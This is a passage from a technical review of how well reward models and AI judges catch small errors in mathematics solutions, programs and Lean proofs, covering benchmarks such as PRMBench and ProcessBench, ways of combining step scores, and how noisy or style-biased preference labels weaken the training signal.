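| Python programs | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Database queries | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100.0% |

In mathematics, an error lowered the probability by a factor of about 12 on average, while the label changed it by a factor of about 2. The comparison is strict, because random changes in either direction increase the measured effect of the label but partly cancel out in the measured effect of the error.

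However, the mathematics edit only added one to the final answer, and the edit to the common-sense questions only changed the chosen letter. Each explanation still supported the original answer, so the judge may have reacted to the contradiction, as the paper acknowledges. The same judge model also rejected most such solutions in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues.

The programs are better evidence because they have no separate final answer for an edit to contradict. In 96 of the 100 programs, the edit changed one symbol or word, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, and the judge had to work out that this made the program wrong. The other four edits made the program crash. The result for database queries is less convincing, because 30 of the 100 edits added an instruction to return no rows, which is odd in any query.

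The reward was less reliable for natural errors than for inserted ones in all four categories, although natural answers also differ in other ways. When the Qwen model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones had the higher average reward 71% of the time for common-sense questions, 83% for mathematics, 78% for programs and 90% for queries.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

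Current models are good at catching errors that lead to a wrong answer in ordinary mathematics problems. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) had nine models grade solutions from 0 to 3. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model deducted marks at least 97.4% of the time. In a smaller set that copied the style of the correct solutions, five of the models deducted marks between 89% and 99.6% of the time. One of these solutions subtracts 3,000 from 18,000, gets 12,000 instead of 15,000, and divides that by 6, carrying the slip through to the answer.

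The models did much worse on 1,001 solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of them, GPT 5 to 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1% and Claude Fable 5 to 16.6%. The newer models did better, and every model gave full marks to more than 90% of the sound solutions, so the best ones were not simply marking everything down. In a separate test on easier problems, people marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions, but also 17% of the sound ones.

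The researchers created these flaws by deleting a step, shuffling the steps, removing a necessary fact from the question, or having a language model write a circular argument. None of these is a calculation slip. Some of the verdicts the researchers count as failures are defensible. For example, GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a supposedly circular solution about a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution is full of invented principles, but it also points out that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is a valid check of the answer.

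Sun and colleagues argue that the models accept bad reasoning because they recognize the right answer. To test this, they took flawed solutions that each of four openly available models had accepted and raised the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts. The answer clearly affects the verdict, but the new answer also contradicts the working, so the reversals may be a response to that contradiction rather than to the original flaw.

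Missing steps are especially hard to detect because the remaining lines are all true and can be consistent with each other. The judge has to reconstruct the argument to notice the gap. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from school mathematics solutions and asked four judges whether the answer followed. The judges approved between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, objected to 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step, compared with 29.3% of those with an invented fact and 2.0% of the intact ones.

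Madiraju points out that approving a solution that skips a step can be reasonable if a reader could work out the missing step. If the museum solution went straight from the prices to £55, the answer would still follow. A reward model should penalize the omission only if the task requires full working or if the missing step depends on something the solution has not established.

### Formal proofs

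In formal mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a checker accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the assumptions and established results. This settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement captures the problem the author had in mind.

A reward model could still help by judging failed attempts. The checker rejects a proof that first goes wrong in its last line just as it rejects one that is wrong from the start. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, they all get a reward of zero and the language model learns nothing from them. A reward model could give more credit to attempts that came closer, or choose which unfinished proof to continue.

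Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested whether language models can recognize correct Lean proofs. They paired correct proofs with wrong ones, 50 pairs for each of five methods:

- One small change to a correct proof, such as giving two assumptions in the wrong order.
- A failed proof with comments that defend its reasoning.
- Python code in place of a Lean proof.
- A typical mistake by a language model, such as using the wrong established result.
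- A long, elaborate proof that fails.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the altered or added text for all five. Lean confirmed that the wrong proofs failed, except for the Python code, which it cannot read. In the pairwise test, a judge had to choose the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the pointwise test, it scored each proof alone and had to give the correct one a higher score. The last two columns give pairwise results:

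| Judge | All pairs, pairwise | All pairs, pointwise | Small change | Long wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 70.1% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.7% | 62.0% | 42% | 42% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4% | 46.8% | 44% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 48.9% | 26% | 36% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 35.2% | 40.3% | 28% | 2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 32.0% | 18.9% | 16% | 0% |

Averaging the two orders gives figures comparable with ordinary pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. On that measure, Opus 4.5 scored about 77%, GPT-5.2 64%, Selene 55% and CompassJudger 47%. Opus may have had an advantage because it produced the errors.

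Selene, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge are models trained specifically as judges, and long wrong proofs misled them far more than small changes did. Inconsistency between the two orders does not fully explain these failures, because across all the pairs CompassJudger chose the wrong proof in both orders 41% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus. CompassJudger also did worse on long wrong proofs in the pointwise test, succeeding on 12% of them compared with 42% of the small changes. Opus did slightly better on the long proofs than on the small changes in both tests, but with 50 pairs per method, these differences could be due to chance.

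The overall scores overstate how well the specialized judges check proofs. CompassJudger got all 50 Python pairs right, a task that requires only recognizing the wrong programming language, but it averaged 19% on the other four methods. Models trained to write Lean proofs did even worse overall. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B succeeded on 9.4% of the pairs, mostly because it nearly always chose whichever proof came first.

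Lean can reject a proof even when every mathematical statement in it is true. In one published example of a long wrong proof, the intermediate statements are all true and together imply the conclusion, but according to the researchers, the last command fails to complete the proof. A judge that checks only the mathematics would find no error. To catch the failure, it would have to predict how Lean handles the command, which the checker can determine by running it.

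The benchmark also doesn't test whether reward models can rank failed proofs, the task for which they would be most useful. Some evidence from programming suggests they can. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* looked at groups of four programs that had all failed their tests. When two programs in a group had passed different shares of the individual checks, the one that passed more had the higher reward 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

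## Scoring reasoning step by step

In the museum problem, a process reward model could give the line 2 × 14 = 26 a low score even if the solution still ends in £55. How much that error lowers the whole solution's score depends on whether the model detects it and on how the developer combines the line scores.

### Where step labels come from

The direct way to get training labels is to have people mark every step. For PRM800K, a public dataset of model-written mathematics solutions, people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. The work is slow, and the right mark is often unclear after the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x is really 3. The next step may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value. Developers therefore often train only on the position of the first wrong step.

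Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because even a failed solution usually starts with several correct steps. They argue that training on such imbalanced labels makes a reward model too likely to label a step correct.

Math-Shepherd, a process reward model from 2023, replaces human marking with an estimate of how often a step leads to the right answer. A language model continues the solution several times from that step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer, so six out of eight gives an estimate of 0.75. Zheng and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on the model that writes the continuations, and that models often reach right answers through wrong steps. In the museum problem, a continuation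 that replaced 26 with 28 without mentioning the change would still reach £55, and the wrong step would get a good label.

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while labels based on continuations estimate the chance of eventual success. That estimate can be high for an error that is easy to repair and low for a correct step that doesn't help reach a solution.

### Combining the step scores

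To compare whole solutions, the developer has to turn the step scores into one number. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Solution | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, but step four scores 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, each 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Twenty steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

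If nine steps of a solution score 0.95 and one bad step scores 0.05, the minimum is 0.05 but the average is still 0.86. Ranked by average, this solution beats one in which every step scores 0.70. The product falls steeply after one bad step, but it falls just as far when every step scores somewhat lower, and it penalizes long solutions even when all their steps score well. The last step's score doesn't reflect an earlier error unless the reward model also lowers its scores for the steps that follow.

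The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for the Skywork process reward models, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error.

The rule for combining step scores often changes which solution is chosen. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compares the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. When applied to the same step scores from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two rules led to different choices on 121 of 500 school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. The number of right answers hardly changed, with 447 under both rules on the school problems and 372 against 369 on the competition problems.

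Zheng also tested omissions by deleting a necessary step from one solution and adding the damaged copy to the candidates. The selection switched to the damaged copy more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.9 percentage points across seven reward models. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which raises the product if the other scores stay the same. But for the Qwen model, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

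### PRMBench

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models recognize different kinds of inserted errors. They had GPT-4o introduce a specified type of flaw into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct.

There are nine categories. In one of them, the solutions contain no errors and simply reach the answer by another route, to test whether a reward model accepts unfamiliar but valid reasoning. The last three columns give scores out of 100:

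| Category | Flaw | People | Average of 14 process reward models | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | Statement that contradicts an established fact | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | Step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 |
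| Domain consistency | Rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 |
| Confidence invariance | False statement made with great certainty | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | Subtly altered statement that still looks right | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| Multi-solution consistency | None | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.4 |
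| Overall | | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 |

The best general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8 overall. The reward models had the most trouble with unnecessary steps, but such steps can be true, so a low score there does not mean that a model overlooks mistakes. The category for subtly altered statements comes closer to testing for small inserted errors, and the best process reward model scored 11 points below people in that category.

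The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing right ones. Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing, which seems too high because only about 16% of the steps are wrong. Flipping a coin for each step would score about 43, and calling every step correct about 46. Math-Shepherd's 47.0 is therefore slightly better than guessing, but hardly better than calling every step correct.

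Many of the models did lean towards approving everything. In this table, the figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ThinkPRM-7B come from Agrawal and colleagues, and the others from Song and colleagues:

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
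| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 36.2 |

Skywork-PRM-7B has the opposite bias here, but in the main results of the same paper it scores 65.1. A different cut-off between right and wrong steps could explain the discrepancy. Any cut-off also hides drops in score that don't cross it. If an error lowers a step's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.5, the benchmark counts the error as missed, although the product of the step scores would fall by a third.

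Step scores may fall only slightly after an error, as they do in one published sample. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines. The altered solution uses a formula for the sum of two sines where it needs their product, but still reaches the right answer, 1/8. Math-Shepherd scored the seven correct steps before the error between 77 and 88 out of 100, and the next seven steps, all labelled wrong, between 64 and 79. ReasonEval-7B scored one of the correct steps at 20.5, lower than any of those seven wrong steps.

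Some of the labels in this sample are debatable. One step labeled wrong is the correct formula for the sum of sines, and another is the correct remark that this formula does not help. The solution also ends with a mention of "the mistake", a clue that would seldom accompany a natural error.

A bias towards approval limits how much best-of-n selection can help. Agrawal and colleagues consider a reward model that accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones, with no finer scores. If a share p of the candidates is correct, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

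$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of candidates grows. Suppose half the candidates are correct and each wrong one contains a single bad step, which the reward model accepts 69% of the time, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did on PRMBench. The limit is then 59%, however many candidates the language model writes. Wrongly rejecting some correct solutions would only mean that more candidates are needed.

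Newer process reward models do better. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 74.6 on PRMBench for a 14-billion-parameter model trained partly on inserted errors, which is still nine points below people. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same measure to medicine and reports scores of 75.4 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. A specialized medical process reward model caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1, because it also marked many correct steps as wrong.

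### Finding the first natural error

ProcessBench uses errors that models made on their own. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to math problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed, so they discarded about 30% and kept 3,400. The solutions they kept may be easier to judge than the discarded ones.

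A reward model has to name the exact first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. The measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the right step and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A model that passes everything scores zero. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a general mathematics model acting as a judge, passed 97.3% of the sound solutions on one set of Olympiad problems but located only 19.5% of the errors, for a score of 32.5.

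This table shows the scores on the easiest and hardest of the four sets of problems, and the average over all four:

| Model | School problems | Hardest Olympiad problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
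| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

GenPRM-7B (2025) and GPRM (2026) both write out an analysis before judging a step. They hold up much better on hard problems than the older process reward models, but still trail o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes no general-purpose models from 2026, so o1-mini's lead probably understates what such models can now do.

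The results suggest that good step labels matter. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on human labels, and it did far better than Math-Shepherd, although the two also have different base models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports very low scores after training a model on automatic labels. But in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without human labels or known answers, and it averaged about 48 on ProcessBench. Their training signal came from the probabilities that a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, with several solutions judged together.

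A check of the final answer would miss many of the errors in ProcessBench. Among solutions with the right answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest Olympiad problems.

ProcessBench and PRMBench use different problems and tasks, so comparing their results does not show how much harder natural errors are for process reward models than inserted ones. PRMBench also draws on the training part of PRM800K, so some of the reward models may have been trained on the original solutions, with every step marked correct. Zheng and colleagues removed from their own model's training data the problems that also appear in ProcessBench.

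### Errors at different stages of a solution

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, sorted errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur. GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions, producing 2,995 flawed ones. The measure is the same as in PRMBench, and the scores here are averages over the error types in each group:

| Kind of reasoning | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
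|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | Step 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
| Dividing it into parts | Step 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
| Gathering relevant facts | Step 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
| Deducing a conclusion | Step 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Checking earlier steps | Step 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Combining results | Step 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to training data that contains too little of the rarer kinds of reasoning. But the kinds with low scores are also those in which the errors come earliest, and process reward models caught early errors less often than late ones on PRMBench too. An early error also affects more later steps, and the correct label for those steps is less clear. Li and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether the kind of reasoning or the position of the error matters more.

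Both models in the table also tended to report errors later than they occurred. If a reward model accepts 2 × 14 = 26 but rejects the total of £53 two lines later, the minimum still falls. Late detection therefore does little harm when ranking finished solutions. It does more harm when a developer uses the scores to decide which unfinished solution to continue or which step to discourage in training. Math-Shepherd tended to report errors too early, which suggests that it rejected sound steps.

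Giving a reward model the rest of the solution can help it locate an error. A model tested by Zhang and colleagues named the wrong step as the first error in 37.6% of cases when it was not given the later steps, and in 15.7% when it was. Solutions often contain false starts that a later step corrects, and a reward model that is not given the correction may treat the false start as the first error.

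### Rephrased steps and false assumptions

Tiwari and colleagues measured how far scores move after fixed edits to solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o made the edits, and the researchers reviewed any that changed the score by more than 0.5. The score for each solution lies between 0 and 1. These are the average changes:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
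| Adding words without new content | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

The harmless edits barely changed the scores, unlike the changes of style that misled many classifiers. For false assumptions, many of the Qwen model's scores fell by the full 1.0, while a substantial group hardly moved. If every score had fallen by either 1.0 or nothing, the average change of −0.78 would mean that about one in five solutions received no penalty.

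Some of those may not have deserved a lower score. The published example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which does no harm if no later step uses it. ProcessBench also contains many solutions that were wrong from the start, and if these were among the originals, their scores could not have fallen much.

The Skywork model's smaller penalty may come partly from how its scores are combined. The researchers used only the score of its last step, which can recover after a bad step in the middle. For the Qwen model, they used the lowest step score, which later steps cannot raise.

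### Whether scoring by step makes small errors cost more

When a process reward model gives a bad step a low score, using the lowest step score as the solution's score penalizes the error equally whether the solution has four steps or forty. A reward model that scores the whole answer does not necessarily do the same. But using the lowest score also penalizes a false alarm as heavily as a real error, and longer solutions give more opportunities for false alarms.

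Based on its PRMBench figures, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would accept every step of a sound 13-step solution roughly 54% of the time (0.954¹³) if its verdicts on separate steps were independent. Under the same assumption, it would still accept every step 39% of the time if one were wrong, so the error would lower the chance of full acceptance by only 15 percentage points. Real verdicts are not independent, and graded scores carry more information than a yes or no, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

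Tests of answer selection give little reason to prefer either method. Gadetsky and colleagues had process reward models choose among eight solutions from the same language model. Those trained with step labels, from people or from automatic estimates, chose a correct answer between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. Two trained only on whether whole solutions were correct did so 60.0% and 60.1% of the time. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the whole-solution scorer did slightly better than the process reward model, but the two models also differed in ways other than their scoring method.

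Checking whether a reward model picks a solution with the right answer is also a poor test of its sensitivity to small errors, because picking a solution with a flawed step still counts as a success if the final answer is right. Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between reward models' PRMBench scores and their success at choosing among eight solutions, though the success rates of the seven models compared were all within 2.4 points of each other.

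No published experiment appears to have trained two reward models from the same base model on the same solutions, one with a label for each solution and the other with a label for each step, and then compared how much their scores fall when a small error is inserted. To compare them fairly, a tester could insert one error into each of a set of new solutions and divide each model's fall in score by the spread of its scores on ordinary solutions. The solutions in which Taşaltı and colleagues changed a single number would be a demanding test, because the judges that read them as a whole missed almost all of those changes.

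## Why preference training overlooks small errors and what training on inserted errors changes

Researchers can make small errors count by scoring each step or by changing what the reward model learns from. Annotators of ordinary preference data often overlook errors. Even when they notice one, the two answers usually differ in other ways, so a reward model can predict the label without detecting the error. Researchers have tried to correct this with pairs that differ in one quality, labels for types of error, and rewards based on checking an answer point by point.

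### What annotators notice

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared the errors people mark in a text with the overall ratings people give it. Crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models that are now many generations old. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresented sources lowered it by much less.

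Raters may care about facts more than this suggests. The crowd workers agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and noise in a measurement makes its estimated effect look smaller. Their overall impression of a text also seems to have influenced what they marked. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text written for a different prompt. They marked these texts as less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

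In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, then checked 300 of the texts for errors themselves. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall rating at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that a confident tone raises ratings, because better texts may sound more confident.

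An error that few annotators notice produces a small margin even if training works perfectly. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the correct answer, a Bradley-Terry model that fits the data exactly has the margin

$$m = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The crowd workers' ratings in *Style Over Substance* imply a margin of 0.08 between a correct answer and one with a single minor error, and 0.36 between a correct answer and one with three major errors. GPT-4's ratings of the same answers imply margins of about 0.4 and 3.5, so the choice of annotator alone can change a reward model's sensitivity several-fold.

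### How style weakens the training signal

Suppose the annotators do prefer the correct answer, but it is also the longer and tidier one. Training increases a pair's margin with a strength of $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model already gives to the preferred answer. If style alone has produced a margin, little strength may be left for learning the fact:

| Margin from style alone | Strength of the training signal |
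|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

With a margin of 3, learning where the Danube ends could reduce the loss on this pair by at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.69 if the two answers had the same style.

If the more polished answer won 95% of the comparisons, a reward model that scored only style would learn a margin of about 3. The plainer answer won the other 5%, and each of those pairs has a training signal of 0.95. The average signal over all pairs is then 0.095, about a fifth of its starting level, and half of it comes from the pairs the plainer answer won. If those answers won because they were correct, these pairs still push the reward model to learn the facts. If they won because of careless labelling or personal taste, the remaining signal is mostly noise.

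This result is calculated, not measured, but it fits the RM-Bench results, where older classifiers often scored a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. It also explains the appeal of training on inserted errors. When two copies of an answer differ in only one fact, style produces no margin, so the training signal starts at 0.50 and only the error can explain the label.

Recent training methods also improve some abilities more than others. *Beyond Rubrics* compares Qwen3-8B with Rubric-ARM-8B, a version trained to judge answers, and gives both the same automatically written scoring criteria. On RewardBench 2, the trained judge scored 18 points higher on following precise instructions and 11 points higher on both staying on topic and mathematics, but only 4 points higher on factual questions, where it reached 51.8%.

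Better instructions improved scores on factual questions far more than training did. The researchers had a stronger model analyze 100 examples and write a reusable guide to judging factual questions. The trained judge scored 65.7% on these questions and the untrained one 64.3% when such a guide replaced the scoring criteria. The examples came from the same benchmark, so the guides may be partly tailored to it. Even so, both judges seem to have had relevant knowledge that was going unused.

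### What wrong labels do to the margin

Annotators may not recognize their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected instead, and people noticed only 9% of the time. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

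To test how labeling mistakes affect reward models, Wu trained two small classifiers on a public preference dataset and swapped the labels of a random share of the pairs. The average margin of the model with 86 million parameters halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and that of the model with 2 billion halved at 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy changed much less at first, falling by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, and reached chance level at 50%.

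The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this difference. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is swapped, the share of labels that favour the better answer falls from $p$ to $p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$. These are the margins that would fit the data exactly:

| Labels swapped | Margin if 95% prefer the correct answer | Margin if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.32 |
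| 30% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The margin shrinks as soon as some labels are wrong, but it stays positive until half of them are. Up to that point, a reward model trained on unlimited data would still rank every pair correctly. With limited data, chance can reverse the order of pairs with small margins, so accuracy falls somewhat. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss most of the damage.

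Which labels are wrong also matters. The classifiers kept most of their ability when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, but nearly lost it when Wu swapped the 30% with the smallest. Pairs that differ by a small error probably have small margins. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas annotators who overlook an error would choose more or less at random. None of the pairs contained inserted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how a particular factual error would affect the score.

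The scores also correlated more strongly with length as the labels got worse. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, yet the correlation with length was 0.39.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models on answers that a language model has deliberately made worse or better. Their method, CROME, starts from about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs and has five steps:

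1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to degrade or improve one quality at a time, while trying to keep the rest the same. To degrade the accuracy of the Danube answer, for example, it could make the river end in the Caspian Sea.
3. The researchers pair each rewrite with its original and label the better of the two as preferred.
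4. They also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question, such as how to repair a bicycle, and label them as ties because neither answer helps.
5. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The preference pairs use the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

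where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal and grows if either answer pulls ahead.

The researchers compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds about as many pairs by mixing in answers to other questions. They trained classifiers and also pairwise models, which read both answers and pick one. The table shows accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B:

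| Model | Held-out pairs from the original data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary training | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Classifier, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Classifier, CROME | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |
| Pairwise, ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

reWordBench alters the prompts and answers of RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. CROME helped most on this test, although its training included none of these changes. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A developer who checked progress only against labels of the same kind would therefore have seen no benefit.

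The classifier's gains on RewardBench came mostly from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 91.2% to 95.7%, a smaller gain than the pairwise model's, which went from 85.9% to 94.4%. These figures are only indirect evidence about small errors, because most of the answers in such a benchmark differ in many ways.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the degraded answers. Srivastava and colleagues compared five versions of CROME, one without tie pairs and four with different kinds of ties. The version without ties did worst on both benchmarks. But it included improved answers as well as degraded ones, and the degraded ones could be less clear or less relevant rather than less accurate. None of the five versions isolates factual errors, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but doesn't show what inserted errors contribute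 on their own.

The choice of rewriting model also matters. When a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, chose the qualities and rewrote the answers, the pairwise model's advantage over ordinary training fell from 6.6 to 4.5 points on RewardBench and from 12.7 to 7.9 on reWordBench. The larger model may have made cleaner changes, or it may have passed on more of its knowledge through the labels.

### Naming the error before scoring the step

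PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), checks each step for errors before scoring it. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps. In the museum problem, 2 × 14 = 26 is a mathematical error, while using £8 for the child's ticket conflicts with the question. In a second pass, the model takes the step and these two predictions as input and estimates whether the step is both correct and useful.

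The training data contain errors that language models made on their own, not inserted ones. About 345,000 of the 400,000 solutions come from PRM800K, where people had marked each step but not recorded the type of error. Another language model labeled the error types for the wrong steps, and the researchers discarded labels that contradicted the human marks. The other 55,000 solutions came from a dataset with automatic labels.

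Pala and colleagues also trained simpler versions. PRMBench tests inserted errors and ProcessBench tests natural ones, on different scales:

| Model | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| One general error category | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| No separate error prediction | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| PRM800K data only | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| PRM800K data only, no separate error prediction | 64.4 | 64.9 |
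| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |

With the full data, predicting errors first adds 2.8 points on PRMBench and 1.9 on ProcessBench. With the PRM800K data alone, it adds only 0.6 and 0.3. The extra 55,000 solutions therefore contributed much of the final result, perhaps because they came from a weaker language model and contained different mistakes. But a version trained with about 200,000 such solutions did slightly worse on both tests.

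Distinguishing the two types of error made almost no difference on PRMBench but added 2.5 points on ProcessBench. The researchers also report that when the reward model guided a language model step by step, the distinction raised average accuracy on six sets of problems from 45.4% to 48.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from two small competitions, where it led to two more correct answers out of 30 and four more out of 40. Accuracy rose on some of the other four sets and fell on others.

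PathFinder-PRM scores higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on inserted errors but lower on natural ones. The Qwen model had more than three times as much training data, all of it labeled automatically. PathFinder-PRM may also have had an advantage on PRMBench, because that test's errors were inserted into solutions from PRM800K.

### When one failed requirement costs the whole reward

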